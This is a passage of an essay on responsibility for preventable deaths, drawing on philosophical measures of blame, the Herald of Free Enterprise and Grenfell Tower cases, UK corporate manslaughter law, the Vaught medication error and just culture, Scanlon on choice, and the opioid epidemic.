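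Suppose a hospital board of 11 votes to close a ward, and patients die as a result. If the vote was 6–5, any one of the six could have kept the ward open by voting the other way. No other votes need to change, so k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. The five who voted against closure score 0. If the vote was 11–0, five other members would have to switch before one member's vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each member scores 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calculates that each voter in a 1,001–0 vote would score 1/501.

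The numbers for the six members in the close vote add up to 6, and those for the 11 in the unanimous vote add up to 11/6. Because the numbers are not shares of a whole, the measure avoids the pie fallacy.

Calculating a degree of responsibility also requires knowing all the facts, which the people involved often did not. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they believed. Suppose a board member thought that a 6–5 vote and an 11–0 vote were equally likely. Her degree of responsibility would be 1 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, so her degree of blame is the average, 7/12, whatever the actual vote. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman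 who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The measure has serious gaps as a guide to what people deserve. A person can lower his score by joining a crowd, without being any less guilty. The two gunmen who illustrated the pie fallacy would score 1/2 each, and 11 such gunmen would score 1/11 each. The measure can also fail to reflect power. If one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one, the second becomes decisive when the first splits the 1,000 votes evenly. That counts as a single change, so the second voter scores 1/2, just as he would if he controlled 499 votes. The formula also leaves out motives, duties and what happened before the vote, so a chairman who hid the doctors' warning from the board would score the same as the members he deceived.

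Even so, it shows how much each member's responsibility depends on the decision rule. Suppose that the ward could close only if all 11 members agreed. With that veto, each member could have stopped the closure alone, so after a unanimous vote each would score 1 instead of 1/6 and could not plead that they were only one voice among many.

### Contributions too small to notice

Sometimes no single act seems to make any difference. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer gives one victim a severe electric shock by turning up a machine in a thousand tiny steps. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one step. The victims are in as much pain as before, but none of them can feel the effect of any one press. Each torturer can say that he made nobody noticeably worse off.

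Parfit thought the torturers were obviously still acting wrongly. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that we can explain such cases without looking at sets of acts. If a thousand steps cause agony, at least one step must make a difference that the victim would report, and any torturer's step could be the one that does. The same reasoning applies to air pollution. Suppose the fumes from 10,000 lorries kill ten people a year in a city. Most of the lorries may make no difference to whether anybody dies, but if we don't know which ones do, it is reasonable to treat each lorry as causing about a thousandth of a death a year. A haulage firm with 500 of these lorries should therefore expect to cause about one death every two years.

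Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such step. If you remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, you eventually have no heap, but perhaps no single removal made the difference. Pain may be similar. This objection is weaker for deaths, since a person is normally either alive or dead on a given day. But Kagan's method can still mislead when the effects of small acts are uneven. The philosopher Mark Budolfson points out that supply chains have slack, so a shopper who refuses one shirt from a dangerous factory may have a much smaller expected effect than the average.

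In later work, Nefsky argued that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. For example, a vote for a candidate who wins easily still helps her win if she could have lost for lack of votes.

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, bases responsibility on what people take part in. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when thousands of airmen together created a firestorm. Leaving out any one crew would probably have saved nobody. Kutz argues that each airman is nonetheless accountable for what they did together, because he intentionally played a part in it. On this view, a clerk who helps to falsify safety records shares responsibility even if a colleague would otherwise have done it, but a cleaner in the same office who takes no part in the falsification does not. The view does not specify how much each participant is to blame,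 and it fits city drivers badly, because they are not engaged in a common project.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

For a long time, English law took an individualist view of companies that killed people. On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized just outside the harbour, killing 193 people.

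The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge, and the captain could not see the doors from there. The company's orders allowed the captain to assume that the ship was ready unless somebody told him otherwise. Another of the company's ferries had sailed with its doors open in 1983. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had dismissed the idea with jokes. After the disaster, the company fitted such lights to its other ships within days.

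The official inquiry concluded that the company, from top to bottom, had "the disease of sloppiness". Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit the crime, but only through a senior person who counted as its "directing mind", such as a director. Lawyers call this the identification doctrine. The prosecution had to prove that at least one such person was personally guilty of manslaughter, and could not add together the lesser faults of several people. In October 1990, the judge told the jury to acquit the company and its five most senior defendants. Prosecutors then dropped the case against the other two.

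As List observes, the law in effect treated the deaths as if a natural disaster had caused them. That would have been reasonable if nobody could have prevented them, but the company had the information, a cheap remedy and the power to order it. It therefore met the conditions for responsibility, even if no director did.

The identification doctrine also favoured large companies. In 1993, four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. The activity centre's managing director had received a letter from former instructors warning that somebody might die. A court convicted him and his small company the following year. In a bigger firm, the letter might have gone to a regional safety officer, and the directors could truthfully have said they had never seen it. Companies could therefore protect themselves by keeping their directors ignorant of danger.

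### The Corporate Manslaughter Act

Parliament replaced the doctrine for these cases with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which took effect in April 2008. "Corporate homicide" is the Scottish name for the offence. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The way senior managers manage or organise those activities must be a substantial element of the breach, but no individual manager has to be guilty of an offence. Jurors may also consider whether attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure.

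This is close to the idea of a group agent. It would have given prosecutors a better case against the ferry company, because they could have combined the captains' requests, the managers' replies and the 1983 incident as evidence of how the company was run.

The government expected the Act to lead to 10 to 13 cases a year, but prosecutors won only a few dozen convictions in its first 15 years, nearly all against small or medium-sized firms. The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical, which had eight employees. A young geologist working for it had died when a pit collapsed on him. The old law might have been enough to convict a company that small. In 2016, the first trial of a National Health Service trust under the Act ended when the judge ruled that there was no case to answer.

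One reason may be the senior management requirement, which brings back part of the old difficulty. In a large organisation, prosecutors have to trace a failure on a ward or building site to the people who run a substantial part of it. They can often get a conviction more easily under health and safety law, which does not require them to prove that the breach caused a death.

Sentencing guidelines introduced in 2016 raised the fines, which now range up to £20 million. Lawmakers have also relaxed the identification doctrine for other crimes. Since December 2023, a company in the United Kingdom can be guilty of fraud and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. In 2025, the government introduced a bill to extend this rule to all crimes.

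### Grenfell Tower

Early on 14 June 2017, a fire started in a fridge-freezer on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of council flats in west London. It spread to the outside of the building and reached the top about half an hour after the first emergency call. Seventy-two people died.

The fire spread so quickly because of a refurbishment that had finished the year before. Contractors had covered the tower with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets and a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. A safer wall was feasible, since the original plan was to use zinc panels, which would have cost about £300,000 more.

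The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024. It found that government and the construction industry had failed for decades to act on the danger of combustible materials on tall buildings. It also accused the manufacturers of "systematic dishonesty", as Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* recounts. The organisations involved had spent much of the inquiry pointing at one another:

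| Organisation | What the inquiry found | Its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Arconic, which made the panels | Hid from customers how badly they burned when bent into the shape chosen for the tower | The designers had to decide whether the panels were suitable |
| Celotex, which made most of the insulation | Added fire-resistant boards to a test in 2014 and misled customers about it | Former employees had behaved unacceptably |
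| Studio E, the architects | Did not check whether the materials were safe for a tall building | Relied on the fire engineers and the cladding firm |
| Exova, the fire engineers | Never finished their report on the refurbishment | Nobody consulted them about the cladding |
| Rydon, the main contractor | Did not make sure that its subcontractors knew what each was responsible for | Relied on specialists |
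| Harley Facades, the cladding firm | Gave little thought to fire safety | Relied on the architects, the manufacturers and the council's inspectors |

In 2020, the inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, said that anyone who took all these companies' statements at face value would have to conclude that nobody had made a serious mistake. There would then be a complete responsibility gap.

The inquiry did not accept this. It found that everyone who helped to choose the materials had assumed that somebody else was responsible for their safety. Exova, for example, said in a draft report that the work would not make fire spread more easily over the outside of the building, but promised to confirm this in a later version. It never produced that version, and nobody insisted that it should.

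By Chockler and Halpern's measure, blaming one another was a poor defence. Choosing the cladding was more like a decision that each party could veto than a majority vote. If any one of the architects, the fire engineers or the council's inspectors had objected firmly that the panels were dangerous, the contractor would probably have had to use something else. If so, each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others' failures do not reduce it. The score would be lower for anyone whose objection the others would have overruled.

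The architects have a partial excuse, because manufacturers who lie about a product make it harder for others to discover the danger. But an architect working on a tall building should check the fire rules without relying on a brochure. The inquiry held that Studio E bore a very significant degree of responsibility for the disaster.

Celotex's defence shows how an organisation can try to pass blame down to its members. A former product manager, who was in his early twenties when he worked on the test, told the inquiry that he had gone along with things he now considered completely unethical. He had felt uncomfortable at the time but thought they were standard practice. On Kutz's view, he was complicit because he knowingly took part. His age and position may reduce his blame, but they don't reduce the company's, because more senior staff approved the plan. A company also can't easily disown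 employees who were doing what it wanted.

### The landlord and the state

Kensington and Chelsea council owned the tower, and a separate Tenant Management Organisation ran it. The inquiry found that both had neglected fire safety for years. The management organisation relied on a fire risk assessor who had exaggerated his qualifications, and its chief executive habitually kept bad news from its board and the council. The council admitted that its inspectors had approved the refurbishment without checking it properly.

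Government officials had known since a test in 2001 that panels of this kind could burn violently, but they neither published the result nor tightened the rules. After six people died in a fire at Lakanal House in south London in 2009, a coroner asked the housing ministry to review its fire safety guidance, but it had not finished by 2017. The inquiry blamed a drive to cut regulation, which had become so dominant that officials "ignored, delayed or disregarded" even threats to life. The ministry's defence was largely that builders had broken the existing rules, while the builders said that the ministry's guidance was unclear, and both claims could be true.

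The inquiry also criticised the London Fire Brigade, whose managers had not prepared it for a fire of this kind. Residents were told to stay in their flats for too long. (How much to hold against the firefighters and call handlers themselves is a question about front-line staff, which needs separate treatment.)

Most of these organisations qualify as group agents, but the refurbishment as a whole does not, because it had no common procedure for deciding whether the wall was safe. The lack of such a procedure was one of the refurbishment's main faults. Thompson's problem therefore arises both between the organisations and among the people inside each one.

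### The criminal case

Nobody has yet stood trial for the deaths. On 30 September 2026, the Metropolitan Police gave prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organisations. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. According to Hits Radio, investigators had looked at the roles of more than 15,000 people and 700 organisations. Prosecutors have promised to decide on charges before the tenth anniversary of the fire in June 2027.

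Three of the 20 organisations have confirmed they are on the list. *Grenfell police investigation moves forward* (Apps, 2026) reports that the police referred the council for corporate manslaughter and the housing ministry for a health and safety offence. The third is the fire brigade, whose possible offences are not public. Nobody can go to prison for corporate manslaughter, and courts have to reduce the fine for a public body.

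Individuals can go to prison for gross negligence manslaughter, but prosecutors would have to prove an unbroken chain of causation from one person's conduct to the deaths. Apps expects defence lawyers to dispute every link. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* also cite the number of possible defendants as a difficulty. In an earlier case, prosecutors charged both a council and one of its employees with manslaughter after seven people died of Legionnaires' disease caught at the council's arts centre in Barrow-in-Furness, but neither was convicted of that charge.

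The 2007 Act also does not cover anything an organisation did before April 2008, so the government's handling of the 2001 test cannot support a charge of corporate manslaughter. The newer rule on fraud by senior managers does not apply to anything that happened before the fire, so a prosecutor who accused a manufacturer of fraud would probably have to identify a directing mind, as in the ferry case.

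The housing secretary, Angela Rayner, apologised "on behalf of the British state" on the day the police handed over their files, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Rayner was not in government when Grenfell Tower burned or when officials ignored the warnings. The apology makes most sense if the state is an agent that remains responsible for what it did under earlier ministers.

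Criminal law only partly follows this idea. The 2007 Act excludes decisions about public policy, such as how a government sets priorities or spends its money. Apps expects that, even on the lesser charge, prosecutors would have to show that the ministry's failures were operational. If they cannot, voters may be the only ones who can hold the ministry to account for the decision to put deregulation first.

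## Judging the worker who made the fatal mistake

Nine years after the Grenfell fire, prosecutors are still deciding whom to charge. By contrast, when a drug error killed a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in December 2017, Nashville prosecutors charged one nurse, RaDonda Vaught, but not the hospital. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. She had missed several warnings that most nurses would expect to notice, but the hospital had also made a well-known mistake easy to commit.

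### What happened on 26 December

Charlene Murphey, 75, had come in with bleeding in her brain and was doing well enough to leave intensive care. That afternoon she went to radiology for a scan and asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. A doctor ordered a small dose of the sedative Versed (midazolam). The order entered the computer at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49.

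A technician told federal inspectors that radiology's own nurses had refused to give the drug because somebody would need to monitor the patient. Murphey's nurse said monitoring was unnecessary and sent Vaught. ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203* reprints these interviews. Vaught was the "help-all" nurse that day, a role with no written job description. She was also training a new colleague and was due in the emergency department for another task.

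The hospital kept drugs in computerised cabinets, which normally release only what a pharmacist has approved for the patient. Vaught typed "VE" under Murphey's name and found nothing. She switched to override, which unlocks many more drugs, and typed "VE" again while talking to the trainee. At 2:59 she took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious.

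Vaught injected it in radiology and left. Murphey lay alone until a porter noticed she was unresponsive, and staff called for help at 3:29. They restarted her heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen, and she died early the next morning.

The table lists the safeguards in order. It draws on the inspectors' findings in *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance for older people. It also draws on *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, a reconstruction by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit.

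| Safeguard | What Vaught did | What the hospital had left weak |
|---|---|---|
| List of drugs approved for the patient | Searched for the brand name and did not try "midazolam" | Let doctors order by brand name while the cabinet searched generic names |
| Limits on overrides | Used an override when nothing was urgent | Let nurses reach a paralysing drug by typing two letters |
| On-screen warning | Went past a red box about urgent orders | Had no special precaution for paralysing drugs |
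| Label and cap | Read the mixing instructions on the back but not the name on the front, and missed "Warning: Paralyzing Agent" on the cap | Kept the vials in the cabinet outside a sealed emergency kit |
| Form of the drug | Mixed a powder, although Versed is a liquid | Nothing specific |
| Barcode scan | Had no scanner to use | Had not introduced scanning in radiology |
| Monitoring | Left straight after the injection | Had no rule in its drug policy on how to monitor patients, and a camera too blurred to show breathing |

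### What happened to the nurse and the hospital

Murphey's nurse recognised the vial within about 15 minutes of receiving it, and Vaught immediately told the doctors what she had done. The hospital told the family about the error but did not report it to regulators, although the law required it to. It told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. It also fired Vaught and agreed a settlement that barred the family from speaking publicly.

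Months later, an anonymous tip alerted the state health department and the federal inspectors. The inspectors threatened the hospital's Medicare payments until it submitted a plan of correction. The department closed Vaught's licensing case without action but later reversed its decision, and she lost her licence. She also went on trial for reckless homicide. CBS News (2022) reported that the jury acquitted her of that charge but convicted her of a lesser one, criminally negligent homicide, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult.

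The nurse faced up to eight years in prison. The judge gave her three years' probation and agreed to erase the conviction if she completed it, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. A state investigator testified that health officials thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the hospital received no punishment.

### Active failures and latent conditions

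In *Human error* (2000), the British psychologist James Reason distinguished two ways of thinking about such cases. Those who take the person approach look for carelessness or weakness in whoever made the mistake. Those who take the system approach assume people will always make mistakes, and ask why the defences did not stop this one.

James Reason pictured defences against accidents as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient, such as taking the wrong vial. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures built in earlier. For example, a confusing search screen can provoke mistakes, and a missing scanner can leave a lasting gap in the defences.

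The number of checks matters less than whether they fail independently. Suppose a wrong drug has to get past four checks, each of which misses one error in 20. If the checks are independent, one error in 160,000 reaches a patient. But if one nurse does all four, she expects to see the right drug after missing the error once, and may overlook it half the time at each later check. Then one error in 160 gets through. Most of the checks that day depended on Vaught, who had already written "Versed" on the bag. A scanner's result would not have depended on which drug she believed it was.

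Reason also argued that the same circumstances tend to produce the same errors in different people, so managers can find latent conditions before anyone dies. Managers could have done so in this case. ISMP had published advice on storing paralysing drugs in 2016 and had already received reports of staff elsewhere making the same error, typing "VE" for Versed and taking vecuronium. Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from its override list by 1 March 2018, nine weeks after Murphey's death, so the change was feasible.

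However, a latent condition may be nobody's fault. For example, the hospital left rocuronium, a similar drug, on the override list because doctors sometimes need it within seconds. Reason's model can explain how an accident happened without showing who deserves blame. It also influences what people look for, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* says of accident models generally. Investigators who had to pick one critical reason for each car crash rarely picked the road. People who use Reason's model look for holes in the organisation, and they will always find some, even when the worker was drunk.

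### Just culture as a procedure

"Just culture" is an attempt to keep the system approach without excusing everything. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set it out for hospitals in 2001. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes a version with three categories, which an investigator can apply as follows:

1. Divide the event into separate acts and judge each one on its own.
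2. Ask whether the person chose the act. Nobody chooses to swap two digits in a dose. The response to a slip like this is to console the person and redesign the task.
3. If it was a choice, ask whether the person saw the danger. A pharmacist who rushes past warnings after years of false alarms no longer sees it. This is at-risk behaviour, and the response is to coach the person and remove whatever rewards the shortcut.
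4. If the person knew that the risk was serious and unjustified, as a surgeon who operates drunk does, the act was reckless. The response is discipline.

Investigators often also ask whether an equally trained colleague would have done the same, which Envision Healthcare's *Establish a Just Culture to Improve Patient Safety* calls the substitution test. If the colleague would have, replacing the worker will probably not prevent the next accident.

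Under the procedure, a worker who knowingly breaks a rule is reckless only if they also recognise the danger. The outcome should not affect the response. A nurse who gives the wrong drug should be treated the same way whether the patient survives or dies, because the mistake is the same.

### Applying it to Vaught

Picking vecuronium from the list was a slip. The nurse chose to use the override, but that choice passes the substitution test fairly easily. A former Vanderbilt nurse testified that cabinet delays affected everyone in late 2017 and that nurses could use overrides to get round them. Murphey had received almost two dozen drugs by override in the days before she died, according to ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022). But on this occasion the approved drug was in the cabinet under its other name, so there was no delay to get round.

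Vaught's failure to read the drug's name on the label is harder to judge. ISMP treats giving the wrong drug as a human error, and it is easy to misread a label when you think you know what it says. But Vaught did not look at the name, although she turned the vial over to read the instructions. She also noticed that the drug was a powder and assumed it was a substitute, perhaps bought because of a shortage. That was a reasonable guess in 2017, when a hurricane in Puerto Rico had disrupted supplies, but it was also a reason to check the name, which would have taken a few seconds.

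Leaving Murphey alone was also a choice, and it would have been risky even with the right drug, because Versed can slow breathing. The substitution test gives a mixed result. Murphey's own nurse thought monitoring was unnecessary, but the radiology nurses had refused the job because they thought monitoring was essential.

ISMP concludes that Vaught was not reckless and that the right response was to console her over the slip and coach her about the habits. Prosecutors compared her to someone driving with her eyes closed. David Ring, a surgeon quoted in AORN's *Lessons Learned From the RaDonda Vaught Ruling*, thinks that anyone who alleges recklessness should say exactly which acts were reckless. That is a good rule, and prosecutors would have struggled to follow it, because they showed that she ignored her training but not that she realised she might kill someone.

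The jury seems to have agreed with ISMP about that. Under Tennessee law, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a serious risk, and criminally negligent if they fail to notice one and that failure is a gross departure from ordinary care. So ISMP and the jury could accept the same account of what Vaught was thinking and still disagree about whether she deserved a conviction. This disagreement is hard to see in the three categories because none of them is negligence. PSNet's *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"* notes that Marx's original paper did include it.

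Vaught probably deserves some blame. She did not know what was in the vial because she had skipped a check whose purpose every nurse understands. She deserves less blame for the override, which her workplace had taught her to regard as normal. Matthew Garvey, who trained and worked with her, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary*, 2026) that he would have fired her too, and that the nursing board should have acted at once. He now plans to defend nurses in similar cases, which is consistent with his view of Vaught because someone can be unfit for a job without being a criminal.

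The same questions apply to the hospital's managers. Leaving vecuronium easy to reach may have been an oversight, or a risk they had stopped noticing. Giving the medical examiner a false cause of death is harder to excuse because, unless somebody failed to pass on the facts, it was a choice made without the time pressure of fetching a drug from a cabinet.

### Does punishment stop people reporting errors?

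The main practical argument against prosecuting nurses is that frightened staff hide mistakes, so hospitals cannot learn from them. Much of the evidence for this consists of what nurses say they would do.

Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at one hospital soon after the verdict. All of them thought that the publicity might affect prompt reporting. Some had faced discipline, or threats of it, over minor errors that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. This matters because hospitals learn about near misses mainly from the people who made them. (Vaught's error was different, since a colleague had already found the vial.)

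Surveys also indicate that fear of blame discourages some nurses from reporting errors, but the results are less one-sided than campaigners suggest. *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses* reports that 53 per cent of 408 nurses surveyed in Jeddah agreed that they would rather not report an error than be blamed for it, while 45 per cent disagreed. After an earlier American case, in which a nurse killed herself following a patient's fatal overdose, close to a third of nurses surveyed in Washington State said they hesitated to report errors.

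Aviation offers better evidence about behaviour. In 2001, Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the same law made reporting compulsory and punished controllers who failed to report, so reduced fear of punishment cannot explain the whole increase. The increase also does not prove that flying became safer.

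A good test may now be possible in Kentucky. Its legislature reacted to Vaught's case by voting unanimously for a law that protects health workers from prosecution for mistakes, though not for deliberate or malicious harm. The law took effect in 2024, and researchers could compare error reports there with those in neighbouring states before and after the change.

Prosecution may also make staff more careful, as its defenders hope. One travelling nurse told KFF Health News that she would no longer override the drug cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait. That would prevent some mix-ups but harm some patients who need a drug quickly.

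### Do system measures save lives?

The case for barcode scanning is fairly strong. In a study published in 2010, Eric Poon and colleagues watched nurses at a Boston hospital give about 14,000 doses on wards with and without scanning. Excluding timing errors, the error rate was 11.5 per cent without scanning and 6.8 per cent with it. Errors that could have harmed a patient fell from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent of doses. The researchers did not assign wards at random, and they counted potential harm rather than deaths. Fatal mix-ups are so rare that a trial would need a very large number of doses to detect a difference in deaths.

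Scanners also lead staff to take new shortcuts. In 2008, Ross Koppel and colleagues found that nurses overrode scanning alerts for about 10 per cent of drugs, often because a barcode was damaged or the equipment did not work well. A hospital that installs scanners but ignores these problems will cause the at-risk behaviour that, under just culture, it is supposed to correct through coaching.

The results for checklists are more mixed. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. The study had no control group, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

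A large randomised trial in northern India tested a childbirth checklist with coaching for staff, covering about 157,000 births. Birth attendants followed far more of the recommended practices, but the mother died or had a serious complication, or the baby died, in 15.1 per cent of cases, compared with 15.3 per cent in the control group. A checklist cannot supply missing drugs, staff or operating theatres. A hospital should therefore not get credit for a system measure until somebody has checked that it works there.

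### Does the system approach excuse too much?

Critics worry that talk of systems excuses careless people. *What 'Just Culture' doesn't understand about just punishment* (Reis-Dennis, 2018) argues on philosophical grounds that someone who knowingly breaks the rules without a good excuse takes an unfair advantage of colleagues who keep them, and treats those colleagues and the patients as less important. Reis-Dennis argues that punishment restores equality when it expresses blame, and that a hospital that disciplines people only to deter others manages its staff as one might manage animals.

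This is a good objection to treating deterrence as the only purpose of discipline, but Reis-Dennis limits it to clear cases of recklessness and malice. It applies only weakly to Vaught. She gained no unfair advantage by using an override if her colleagues were using them every day, and she did not decide to ignore the name on the vial the way a doctor decides to leave an operation to take a personal call. Reis-Dennis does directly challenge one part of just culture, because he thinks punishment can reasonably depend partly on how much harm resulted. Murphey's widower, who wanted the maximum sentence, might have agreed, but her son said that Murphey would have forgiven Vaught.

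Another worry is that managers will say "the system failed" and leave it there. At Vanderbilt, the focus on one person protected them, and Reason had pointed out that managers have an interest in separating a worker's mistake from the institution. But blaming the system would protect them too if nobody asked who runs it. The answer is to treat each latent condition as a decision that somebody made or failed to make. That means asking who chose the cabinet's search settings, whether anyone in the pharmacy read ISMP's advice in 2016, and whether they had the authority to act on it.

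Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also worked as an airline pilot, makes the opposite complaint, that just culture still blames people. Somebody has to decide whether an act was a slip or reckless, and it is usually an employer with its own reputation to protect. Dekker would ask instead who has been hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it. Reis-Dennis quotes him calling backward-looking accountability "pretty useless".

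Dekker is right about the conflict of interest. Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught about a week after Murphey died, when the public knew nothing of the hospital's part in the death. Dekker's questions also draw attention to the family, whom the settlement bound to silence. But if the judge is biased, someone less biased should judge instead, such as an independent panel that examines managers as well as nurses. If nobody made these judgements, a hospital would have no fair way to distinguish Vaught from a nurse who stole the sedative and injected the patient with water.

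## Weighing the choices of the people who died

Charlene Murphey did nothing to bring about the mix-up that killed her. Many other people who die preventable deaths took a risk, for example by swallowing a pill or driving without a seat belt, and critics say they have only themselves to blame. This can mean the person acted foolishly, or that nobody owed them more protection. Both may be true, but one does not follow from the other. A hotel guest who dives into a shallow pool may be careless, and the hotel may still have owed him a sign showing the depth.

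### Scanlon's value of choice

In his 1986 lecture *The Significance of Choice*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked why it matters that someone could have avoided a harm by choosing differently. He considered how valuable the choice was to that person beforehand, rather than arguing that people who take a risk forfeit their right to complain. A menu, for example, is valuable because it usually helps diners get food they like, but it is much less valuable to someone who can't read it.

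Scanlon's main example is a city that has to move hazardous waste away from a residential area. Digging it up will release some dangerous chemicals, so the city fences off the site and warns everyone to keep away. One resident hears the warnings, gets curious, climbs in and becomes ill. On Scanlon's account, she may have no complaint against the city, because it did as much to protect her as anyone could reasonably ask. This can be true even if she does not deserve her illness. If the city had only put up one small sign in a language that few residents could read, people who wandered in would have a strong complaint, although they too could have stayed away.

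The question is therefore whether people had good enough opportunities to avoid the harm, which depends on what they knew, what else they could do, how often ordinary people make the same mistake, and what further protection would cost. A city should probably build a $5,000 fence if it would keep out most trespassers, but it need not spend $50 million on guards to stop the last one.

A person can choose voluntarily and still have had a poor opportunity to choose. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a software update without reading the terms. It would be absurd if that click obliged him to hand over his house.

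In *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, Voorhoeve (2007) changes the waste example to test the theory. Suppose the city can afford only one of two campaigns. A plain notice would reach everybody, but a resident called Curious would ignore it and get hurt. A more vivid warning would keep Curious away but would not reach Walker, who would stroll past the site unaware of the danger and be hurt just as badly. Most people would prefer the plain notice, because Curious could avoid the harm and Walker could not.

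Voorhoeve doubts that Scanlon can explain this preference. If an opportunity is valuable because it tends to lead to good results, it is worth little to someone likely to misuse it, so Curious seems no better off than Walker. One solution is to count what people could have gained from an opportunity as well as what they were likely to gain.

Addictive drugs make the problem harder. Addiction makes bad choices more likely, so whoever causes an addiction also makes the addicted person's later opportunities less valuable.

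### Luck egalitarianism and the imprudent

Luck egalitarians hold that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the consequences of their own free choices. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished brute luck, such as being born blind, from option luck, the result of a gamble one could have declined. Luck egalitarianism appeals to a common sense of fairness. If two neighbours earn the same and one gambles her savings away, it seems wrong to make the other replace the money.

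In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that this view abandons people who act imprudently. She described an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and crashes. On a strict version of the view, paramedics who learn that he was at fault have no duty of justice to save him. Anderson also argued that the state would have to pry into people's lives to decide how much each person was to blame for their troubles. She thought that a society of equals owes every citizen the conditions for living as an equal, and that nobody can lose this claim through one foolish decision.

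Luck egalitarians can answer that compassion requires saving the driver even if justice does not. But that makes the rescue a favour, and most people think he is entitled to an ambulance. A better answer is to treat him and send him a bill, or to make all drivers buy insurance. Reckless people then pay some of the cost of their recklessness, and nobody is left to die.

Defenders of choice-based views also often count a choice only if the person's options met certain conditions, as Hyams (2019) notes in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*. This brings them close to Scanlon, though the emphasis differs. A luck egalitarian starts by asking how freely someone took a pill, whereas Scanlon would also ask what the manufacturer, the doctor and the state did to make that choice safe.

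### OxyContin and the states with triplicate forms

In the United States, more than 900,000 people have died in the opioid epidemic since 1999. Most of them took the opioids themselves, so these deaths are a good test of how much individual choices explain preventable deaths. Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, is chemically similar to heroin.

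Five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) then required doctors to write prescriptions for such drugs on triplicate forms and report them to the state. Purdue expected the paperwork to deter doctors there from prescribing, so it concentrated its marketing elsewhere. OxyContin use per person over the next two decades was about 50 per cent lower in these states, according to NBER's *Tighter Prescription Regulations Limited the Rise of Opioid Use*.

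Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, compared how overdose deaths changed in the two groups of states. Before 1996, the states with triplicate forms had higher death rates. Soon after OxyContin's launch their rates were lower, and deaths there continued to grow more slowly for twenty years. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute, the other states would have had an average of 34 per cent fewer overdose deaths a year from 1996 to 2017 if their initial exposure to OxyContin had been the same as in these five states.

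The forms probably didn't save lives just by discouraging all opioid prescriptions, whatever Purdue did, because the states already had them before 1996, when their death rates were higher than other states', and the later gap lasted long after they had abandoned the forms. Arteaga and Barone also link the epidemic to OxyContin's early marketing, using a different source of variation between places. The 34 per cent probably understates OxyContin's total effect, because the baseline is a state with less of the drug rather than none.

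People in Indiana were as free to refuse a pill as people across the border in Illinois, but they were more likely to be offered one, and many more of them became addicted. Differences in character are a poor explanation for this, because the more prudent group of states would have had to become the less prudent one just after 1996.

### People who moved

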